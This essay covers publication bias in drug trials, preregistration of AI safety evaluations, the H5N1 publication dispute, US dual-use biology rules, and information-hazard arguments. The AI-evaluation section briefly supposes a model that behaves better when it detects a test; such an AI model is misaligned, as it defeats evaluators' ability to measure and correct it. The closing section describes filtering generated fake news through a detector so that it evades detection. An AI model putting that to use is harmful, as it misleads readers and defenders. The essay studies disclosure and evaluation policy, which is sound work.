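Publication bias is the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones. Measuring it requires a list of all the studies, including the unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a list, because companies must register every trial they intend to use to seek its approval for a drug. They also specify in advance the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked, and later submit the results and raw data.

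Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For each of 74 trials, which had 12,564 patients in all, they compared the agency's verdict with the journal article. If they could not find an article, they wrote to the manufacturer.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
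|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 percent. A doctor who read all 51 published articles would have found 48 positive, or 94 percent. If every article had agreed with the FDA, the doctor would have found 37 positive, or 73 percent. So non-publication raised the apparent success rate from 51 to 73 percent, and reframing raised it from 73 to 94. The split depends somewhat on the order of calculation. If the companies had published all 74 trials but still reframed the same 11, the rate would have been 66 percent, and non-publication would account for the larger part of the increase, from 66 to 94.

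In all 11 reframed trials, the primary outcome showed no significant benefit. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another outcome. Reframing is easy when a trial measures many outcomes. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result, which they can then present as the outcome the trial was designed to test.

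The journal articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Across all 12 drugs, the average difference between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third larger. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so doctors were wrong only about the size of the benefit.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article covering several trials, which probably overstates the gap a little. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such articles can be a problem too, because a failed trial is easy to miss among successful ones.

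A later analysis, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, extended the set to 105 trials. Of the 52 that the FDA had not judged positive, 25 were published, but ten of those articles reported the result as positive and another five claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. A busy reader would have recognized only the remaining ten as failures.

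These studies concern benefits, but AI risk findings are closer to reports of harm. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes antidepressant trials in which suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts went unreported because someone had coded them as "emotional lability", hospital admissions or treatment failures, terms that few people would search for.

### Registration before the first patient

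The FDA's list was of little use to doctors, who mostly relied on journals. The public register ClinicalTrials.gov had opened in 2000, but many companies ignored it. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help children and adolescents and might have made some of them suicidal. A leaked 1998 company document had recommended managing the release of such data to limit commercial damage. The company denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online.

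That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced a new condition for publication. For trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, the journals would consider an article only if the sponsor had publicly registered the trial before enrolling its first patient. A company that wants to publish its successful trials in these journals therefore has to register trials before it knows which will fail. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted 13,153 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2005 and 22,714 in October.

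In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Sponsors must also generally post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, though they can delay this for products the FDA has not yet approved. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Suppose a company registers six trials of a painkiller, each with pain after 12 weeks as its primary outcome. Three years later, four articles have appeared, and one of them reports better sleep as its main result. Anyone who checks the register can see that two trials have no published results and that one article changed its main outcome, without any employee having to break an NDA. The reader still doesn't know what the two missing trials found, but can ask the company about them by registration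 number and treat the other four as an incomplete set.

### Results and compliance

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance. Twelve of these trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which researchers could have presented as the main result before registration.

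The drop from 57 to 8 percent does not show what share of the earlier successes were flukes that registration would have exposed, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials with no control group. Ordinary heart care had also improved by 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The trials were publicly funded, so they are weak evidence of what manufacturers do.

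The broadest evidence on manufacturers is a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. The company-sponsored studies reported favorable results on effectiveness 27 percent more often and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. They did no worse on standard checks of method, such as proper randomization, and better on blinding, which keeps participants and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. One possible explanation is that companies pick more promising drugs to test. They may also test against weak competitors or leave failures unpublished. Registration helps mainly with unpublished failures. A company can still register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's without breaking any rule.

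Many researchers have broken the rules too. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half were adequately registered, meaning that they were registered before they ended, with a clearly named primary outcome. Of the 147 that were, 46 (31 percent) had published articles that differed from the register on that outcome. The editors had required registration but often did not compare the entry with the article.

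DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (64 percent), including 1,722 (41 percent) on time. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which suggests that many results were missing because of neglect rather than commercial interest. The government had not yet fined anyone, and the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. The study checked only the register, so some of the missing results may have been in journals, but public data were enough to identify more than 1,500 trials with no results posted there.

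Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved somewhat. The 2022 update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* covers 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive. Journals reported seven of the other 15, or 47 percent, as failures, compared with about a tenth of such trials for the older drugs. Registration probably contributed, though 15 trials are too few to say how much.

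### Advance registration of AI evaluations

Several researchers have proposed registering AI evaluations in advance, and a few studies have done it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what developers should report when they test models for chemical and biological weapons risks. Under one item, the developer states what results would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, it must also say whether it committed to that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the checklist's invented example, a developer tells British and American government testers that any three of five listed results would move the model to a higher risk tier. The developer may still change its mind later, but must say so.

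Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. The reports predate the checklist, but it is still disappointing that readers could not tell what a failed test would have looked like.

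Other proposals would start earlier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish a verifiable plan before they finish building the test, including how they will choose its tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. Rerunning such an experiment costs very little, so someone can keep adjusting it until it gives the desired answer and leave the discarded runs out of the paper.

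Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why the size of a test also belongs in the plan. Suppose a model is either risky, giving a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts, or acceptable, doing so half as often. If it gives no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts, the odds that it is the risky kind are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, and *p* at 1 percent, this comes to about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold. If *p* is 0.1 percent, it comes to 0.77, and a clean result is barely evidence. A tenfold cut would then take about 4,600 prompts. If a developer registered *n* and the rate of harm it was looking for, outsiders could work out before the test whether a clean result would mean much. The formula assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that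 the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

The most substantial attempt so far was a randomized trial in 2025 of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. For eight weeks, 153 people had either AI models or only the internet, and there was no significant difference between the groups in how many completed the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the team registered the trial on the website AsPredicted before participants began, and registered the statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group. An organizer wrote for METR in 2026 that experts' advance predictions proved very useful because most had expected a larger effect.

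AsPredicted keeps an entry private until an author releases it, so it guards against researchers changing their planned outcomes but would not necessarily reveal a trial whose results were never reported. After the results were in, an advisory board weighed the risks of publication and authorized it. Two funders each had a seat on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, which gave it an interest in the decision. There is no sign that this affected the result.

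No public register for AI safety evaluations comparable to ClinicalTrials.gov appears to exist, and one would be harder to enforce. Medical editors could demand registration because drug companies wanted to publish in their journals, and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. AI developers publish their own safety reports, if they publish any, and decide which of their employees' papers are released. Drug trials also leave records with patients, hospitals and ethics boards, but an engineer can run an AI evaluation alone in an afternoon and delete it, so a developer could run ten evaluations and register only one.

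It is also hard to decide when registration is due. A drug trial can be registered before its first patient enrolls, but an AI model keeps changing, and its developer may use it internally for months before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR questions the comparison with clinical trials on these grounds, arguing that such trials suit products whose main danger is to the customer. Registering each test just before launch would also leave little time for careful work. According to the organizer of the biology trial, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A standing plan that covered a series of models would fit this pace better than a new entry for each one.

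Evaluators also need freedom to improvise, because if they use only a registered list of prompts, they may miss the wording that gets a dangerous answer and so underestimate the risk. It therefore makes sense to register the question, the minimum testing effort and the result that would count as dangerous, and to let evaluators add methods as long as they report them.

Secrecy is the hardest problem. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing results before release could tip off competitors, who might then rush out their own models, and even a register entry could reveal that a new model exists. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out that listing hazardous research in a register could draw attention to it, while omitting it could leave gaps that even a novice could notice. Developers could lodge sensitive plans with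 a government tester and publish only a hash of each, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Outsiders could then count the plans and ask about any that never led to a result, without learning what they contained.

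## Dangerous biology, 2001 to 2026: review before publication

At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists who had voluntarily paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms agreed on safety rules for resuming them. The rules covered laboratory accidents but not the risk that someone might use published research to cause harm.

That second worry became prominent in 2001, when Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra published a paper on mousepox in the *Journal of Virology*. They had wanted to control plagues of mice with an altered virus that would make the animals infertile. Instead, the virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some that had recently been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox deadlier too.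 The team debated at length whether to publish and decided that a public warning was worth the risk. The wider argument began only as the paper came out. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies proposed a standing group of experts to advise on such cases, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to address dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or for harm.

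### The recommendation of December 2011

The board got its hardest case in the autumn of 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but about 60 percent of people known to have caught it had died. Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin his to *Nature*. The government asked the board to review both before publication.

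On December 20 the government announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusion that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but to leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. The Department of Health and Human Services passed the advice on as a non-binding recommendation, so the authors and editors could have ignored it.

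Board members, who had been unanimous, explained their reasoning in *Science* the following month, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They argued that publishing the general result would warn governments to prepare for a virus that might arise naturally, while publishing the details would mainly help someone build it. They admitted that the risk was hard to estimate, since it depended on the intentions and skills of unknown people, but the possibility of a pandemic that killed more people than the 1918 flu decided the matter for them. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

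The board proposed to publish the warning but give very few people the details needed to repeat the work. This was sensible only if defenders could manage without those details, which included the mutations that public health laboratories wanted to look for when tracking bird flu.

### The reversal of March 2012

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments, and the journals held the papers back. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some of them directly involved in the research, to read the full and redacted versions under tight security. The group preferred full disclosure on public health grounds and considered redaction "not viable" for these two papers, but wanted a communications plan and a safety review before publication.

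Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again in private on March 29 and 30. The members questioned the authors, heard unpublished data on the virus's natural evolution and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's, "but not as currently written". He would have to clarify some of the science and add no information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

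The majority had come to see the papers as less dangerous and more useful. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New field data suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help with surveillance and vaccine planning. The majority also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding health information, which could damage the cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

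The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, and that his paper was therefore "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits. They argued that mutations selected in a laboratory might differ from those that arise in nature, and that looking for the wrong ones could distract surveillance teams already too weak to spot a new strain in time.

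Much of this disagreement was about whether the altered viruses were still highly lethal. The WHO group had noted that neither team designed its study to measure lethality, so more argument about the same data could not have settled the question. The board had to choose between publishing and withholding the papers without knowing how dangerous the viruses were.

In April the health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. Review delayed the details by four to six months and improved the papers somewhat, but did not keep anything secret permanently.

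### Why redaction failed

In December the government had promised a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody built one. The WHO group listed questions that had to be settled first, including who qualified, which organization decided, how to send the details securely and whether recipients could keep them confidential. The people with the best claim to the details were spread across many countries, often where the virus was circulating. Leaving some of them out would weaken surveillance, but each added recipient increased the risk of a leak. By May, discussions had led to the conclusion that the system could not be ready quickly, if at all, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

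Export-control law also made restricted sharing harder. It covers some technical information as well as goods, but the American rules generally exempt openly published research. If researchers withhold part of a paper, that part can lose the exemption, and they may need a license to send it to a foreign health ministry. A timeline presented to the university association COGR (2012) records that the manuscript was found to fall under export control around the time of the Geneva meeting.

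A government that cannot order a journal to reject a paper may still be able to use export control to stop the author from sending it to the journal. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a license.

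Secrecy also came too late, because Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw his paper, and referees, editors and colleagues had read the drafts. Neither team had used novel methods, so the WHO group thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what a redacted version left out. Redaction would have had some value in slowing down less skilled readers, but they were also the least able to use the details.

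Both sides of the NSABB vote still wanted a system for restricted sharing, because they expected future papers to need one. Restricted sharing is easier when only a few people need the details. In 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a risk report that Anthropic had issued that February. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* includes SecureBio's description of the review as the first of its kind. Sharing one document with a single organization avoids most of the difficulties that made the flu plan fail. Such a review can check a developer's conclusions, but it does little for health officials who would need the details to prepare.

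### Reviewers convened by the funder

NIH had funded both flu studies, and its staff also supported the board and planned its meetings. Ten days after the government announced the December recommendation, Collins and two other senior NIH figures, Anthony Fauci and Gary Nabel, defended the research in a *Washington Post* article titled "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) argues that after this no virologist felt able to disagree in public. He is a fierce critic of such experiments, and his claim is hard to test. The three officials could also have defended the experiments without wanting every detail published. Still, NIH's leaders had publicly defended the work's value before their staff arranged the second review.

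Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, criticized the March meeting in a letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy. He wrote it on April 12, 2012, and it leaked the next day. Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. He wrote that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He thought officials had wanted a way out of their dilemma more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

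CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out Osterholm's complaints. He said the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody from frontline surveillance had tested the claim that the data would help surveillance. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard, because it ignored careless researchers who might copy the work in laboratories without proper precautions. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a result that was not in his paper, and Osterholm expected it to revive the dispute when the next manuscript arrived.

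Patterson replied on April 25. She denied that NIH had designed the agenda to produce a particular outcome and pointed out that Osterholm had received a draft on March 21 without commenting on it. He had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself, and she had no record of the experts he said he had tried to get invited. Officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had covered surveillance, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough. She also wrote that the board already consisted of disinterested experts.

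Her reply is convincing about procedure but weaker on that last point. A retired judge or a plague specialist on the board might be impartial and still depend on a flu researcher to say how hard the experiment was. Osterholm was not neutral either. He had lost the vote, and CIDRAP News belongs to his own center, though it reported Patterson's side fully. His vote for Kawaoka's paper also suggests that the agenda alone did not determine the result. Outsiders cannot check whose account is fairer because the meeting was closed, but they can read the dissenters' arguments, which the board published next to the majority's.

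The researchers wanted to publish, and the agency that had funded them had reason to show that the work was valuable and safe, whereas an AI company with an embarrassing test result has reason to withhold it. A reviewer who depends on an institution can be too willing to release a finding or too willing to withhold it. Osterholm's remedy, technical advice from people with no stake in the decision, would help in either case.

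### US rules from 2012 to 2026

The government issued a policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. It covered federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the work was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Agencies had to review proposals and progress reports and agree with researchers on precautions, which could include when and how to communicate the results. If the precautions were not enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it. The board welcomed the policy because it thought the worst time to discover a problem was after the manuscript was finished.

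A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties to review research. That October, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new properties such as easier spread. It ended the pause in 2017 with a new review process for research on potential pandemic pathogens. A May 2024 policy merged the two review systems and extended them to more research. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

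The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, keeps nearly the same seven effects but drops the list of pathogens. Federal agencies may no longer fund research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of those effects and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering the kind of work that Fouchier and Kawaoka did. The government had funded that work, which was published in full 14 years earlier.

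Research that might fall under the ban goes to a new independent review body, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. These are improvements on 2012, but the funding agencies set up the body, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the final decision.

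The policy contains few firm rules on publication. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and a project's safety plan may require the researchers to alert publishers before they submit a paper. Universities and other research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, laboratory safety or confidential business information, so a cautious lawyer could find many grounds to object to a paper. The list of serious harms also includes an "information hazard", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2011. An agency could therefore refuse to fund a study partly because of what people would learn from it. That would prevent a dangerous recipe, but it could also prevent a warning, and without the study nobody could tell which.

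A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy is so vaguely worded that it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. According to the same article, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If that count is right, the suspension included a good deal of work that few people would call a pandemic risk.

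NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also gives mid-November as the planned starting date. The ban does not cover organizations that take no federal money, and ending privately funded work would require a new law. The ban also exempts purely computational research, such as designing a new organism with software, unless it involves countries, institutions or individuals on a government list of concern.

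### Mirror life, December 2024

The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each major type. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against doing so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by their molecular shape and might fail to detect mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also leave them alone. The group also published its evidence in a technical report of about 300 pages.

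Several of the signatories had been working toward mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up the work. They published a risk finding against their own research interests, without waiting for a funder or a government board to decide whether the public should hear it.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had an easier choice than the board had in 2011. They expected the bacteria to take at least another decade and a large investment to build, so they had no complete method to withhold. The people who most needed the warning were those who might build the organism or fund the work, and a private message could not have reached all of them. Publication did tell hostile governments that such a weapon might be possible, but it gave everyone else years to agree on limits, and the technical difficulty provided some protection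 in the meantime.

The warning seems to have had some effect. Nineteen months after the article appeared, the 2026 policy explicitly banned funding for creating mirror organisms, although it does not credit the article. According to Huxiu, no government had yet outlawed the research, and some scientists thought a ban premature. Those objections are easier to judge because the evidence is public. If the original group had shared its concerns only with officials, skeptics would have faced a ban without seeing the arguments for it.

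### Embargoes without a patch

A software embargo can end once users have a patch. The closest equivalent for a dangerous pathogen is a vaccine, which takes months or years to develop, test and distribute, and still leaves many people unprotected. There is also no vendor that a publication deadline could pressure to act faster. An institution allowed to withhold a biological finding until the danger has passed might therefore be able to withhold it forever.

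Sometimes a finding can be withheld until there is a cure or treatment. In 2013 California researchers described what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. The sequence has since become public, and government scientists have found that an existing antitoxin neutralizes the toxin. But the H5N1 papers came out without any comparable protection. The board released them because a majority no longer thought them dangerous enough to withhold, and because withholding them also had drawbacks.

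A fixed date for reconsidering the decision could replace the missing patch date. On that date, reviewers who had neither funded nor carried out the work would have to release the details or publish a reason for keeping them secret. The general warning could be public from the first day. The H5N1 dispute came close to this by accident, when revised manuscripts and the WHO meeting forced a second review within about three months. A review date would prevent details from staying secret merely because nobody had reconsidered them, though it would not make a dangerous recipe safe to print.

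## AI research, 2011 to 2023: arguments for and against withholding results

In 2011, the year the H5N1 dispute began, AI researchers published most of what they found, and few thought their results could be dangerous. By 2023, OpenAI was declining to disclose the size of its newest model. The arguments for and against withholding results came partly from philosophy and partly from software security.

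### Kinds of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the harms that true information can do into more than 30 kinds, only a few of which matter for AI risk findings. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, because knowing that something is possible is sometimes enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker with many options can learn from a warning which to try first. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since people infer that a hidden idea is valuable. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field gives people in general the means to do harm, as physics did before 1945.

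Some information hazards can hurt the public, but the term also covers harms to whoever holds the information. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival becomes stronger by learning something. An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or a damaged reputation when awkward facts come out. A company that ignored warnings about its chatbot could truthfully call a report on its conduct an information hazard, even if the report put nobody else in danger. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore does little to show whether it should be withheld unless the speaker says who would be harmed.

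Preventing embarrassment can be an unselfish reason for secrecy. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. An AI company could reasonably argue that its staff would write down fewer worries if every internal message might become public. This argument supports keeping discussions and drafts private, but it is much weaker as a reason to hide test results.

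Bostrom did not weigh the hazards against the benefits of openness, and he thought the best response was often to do nothing. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be skeptical when insiders insist on secrecy. People who use his terms to justify withholding information tend to omit these warnings.

### The unilateralist's curse and its reverse

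Suppose 20 research groups independently discover a way to make AI models help with a biological weapon, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

When any one holder of a secret can release it, the most optimistic holder decides for everyone, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

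In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each holder of a piece of information sees the true value of releasing it plus a random error. If the true value is -1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single holder has a 16 percent chance of wrongly favoring release. The chance that at least one holder does so rises to about 50 percent with four holders and 58 percent with five. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was probably known to only four governments until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

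Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good become less willing to act alone. Those who hold the same finding can pool their evidence, or defer to a law or a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can consider what it means that nobody else has published. In a version of the model where good and bad releases are equally likely, a lone holder should release whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but with four holders, each should wait until the estimate exceeds one unit. In the 20-group example, a majority vote would lead to the wrong decision only if 11 or more groups made the same mistake, and the chance of that is below one in a billion.

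The same arithmetic works against publication when everyone has to agree. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw that the public ought to know about, and the report needs approval from the evaluator's own board, the developer's lawyers, the developer's security team and a government agency. Each approves such reports 80 percent of the time. The chance that all four approve is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so 59 percent of the findings that should appear do not, although each party is right four times out of five. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If any three of the four parties could authorize release, 82 percent of the findings would appear. To match that while keeping all four vetoes, each party would have to be right 95 percent of the time. Anyone who cites the curse as a reason for caution should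 therefore also count how many people can say no.

Both calculations assume that the parties make their mistakes independently. If all 20 groups rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a release will be closer to 5 percent than to 64. If four reviewers rely on the same memo, the share of good findings they approve will be closer to 80 percent than to 41. But shared mistakes make the majority vote much less useful, because people who all believe the same wrong thing will vote for it. Holders also influence one another. Once one group has published, the others have little reason to stay silent.

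A loss of independence does more damage when the reviewers share an interest. If all four depend on the developer's goodwill, they will lean toward refusing embarrassing reports, and 80 percent is too high an estimate for any of them. At 50 percent each, with their remaining errors still independent, only about 6 percent of the findings would be published. The principle of conformity does not apply here because it covers only people acting out of concern for the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier draft (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), notes that a self-interested holder can also go wrong because what is good for the holder may be bad for everyone else.

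Whistleblowers are the hardest case for the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, under their principle, Ellsberg should apparently have kept quiet, and suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. In the 2013 draft, they point out that outsiders cannot judge a secret without being told it, so the holder may have to imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. They also worry that conformity would help already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, stick together.

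*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasizes their paper's admission that history does not clearly favor conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the mavericks who were right. Neither side has counted cases, so the historical question is still open. For AI risk findings, who gets a vote matters more than the historical record. Consulting other experts before publishing a method of attack is sensible, since they might see a danger the finder missed. But if the finding is that a company ignored a warning, the others who know are mostly its employees, and their agreement to keep quiet is poor evidence that silence is best.

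### Why software's norms may not fit AI

AI researchers began to argue about publication in earnest in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for most of the year. They borrowed many of their arguments from software security. Critics of OpenAI's decision, for example, said that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy protects nobody for long. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this reasoning was right for software but might be wrong for AI.

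Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little from a result they could have discovered themselves, or from one they cannot understand or use. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they would not have known otherwise, if more people start working on a solution, and if a solution exists that is cheap enough to reach everyone who needs it.

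Publishing a software flaw often does well by these measures, because someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway, and a patch is usually quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, who showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility.

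Misuse of AI is often more like the lock problem. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, to study the threat and defend against it. They found that if an attacker ran Grover's articles through the researchers' detector and kept only those it missed, these were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. The most likely defenders, such as Facebook, already employed experts who could have made the same discoveries,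 so they might learn little from publication.

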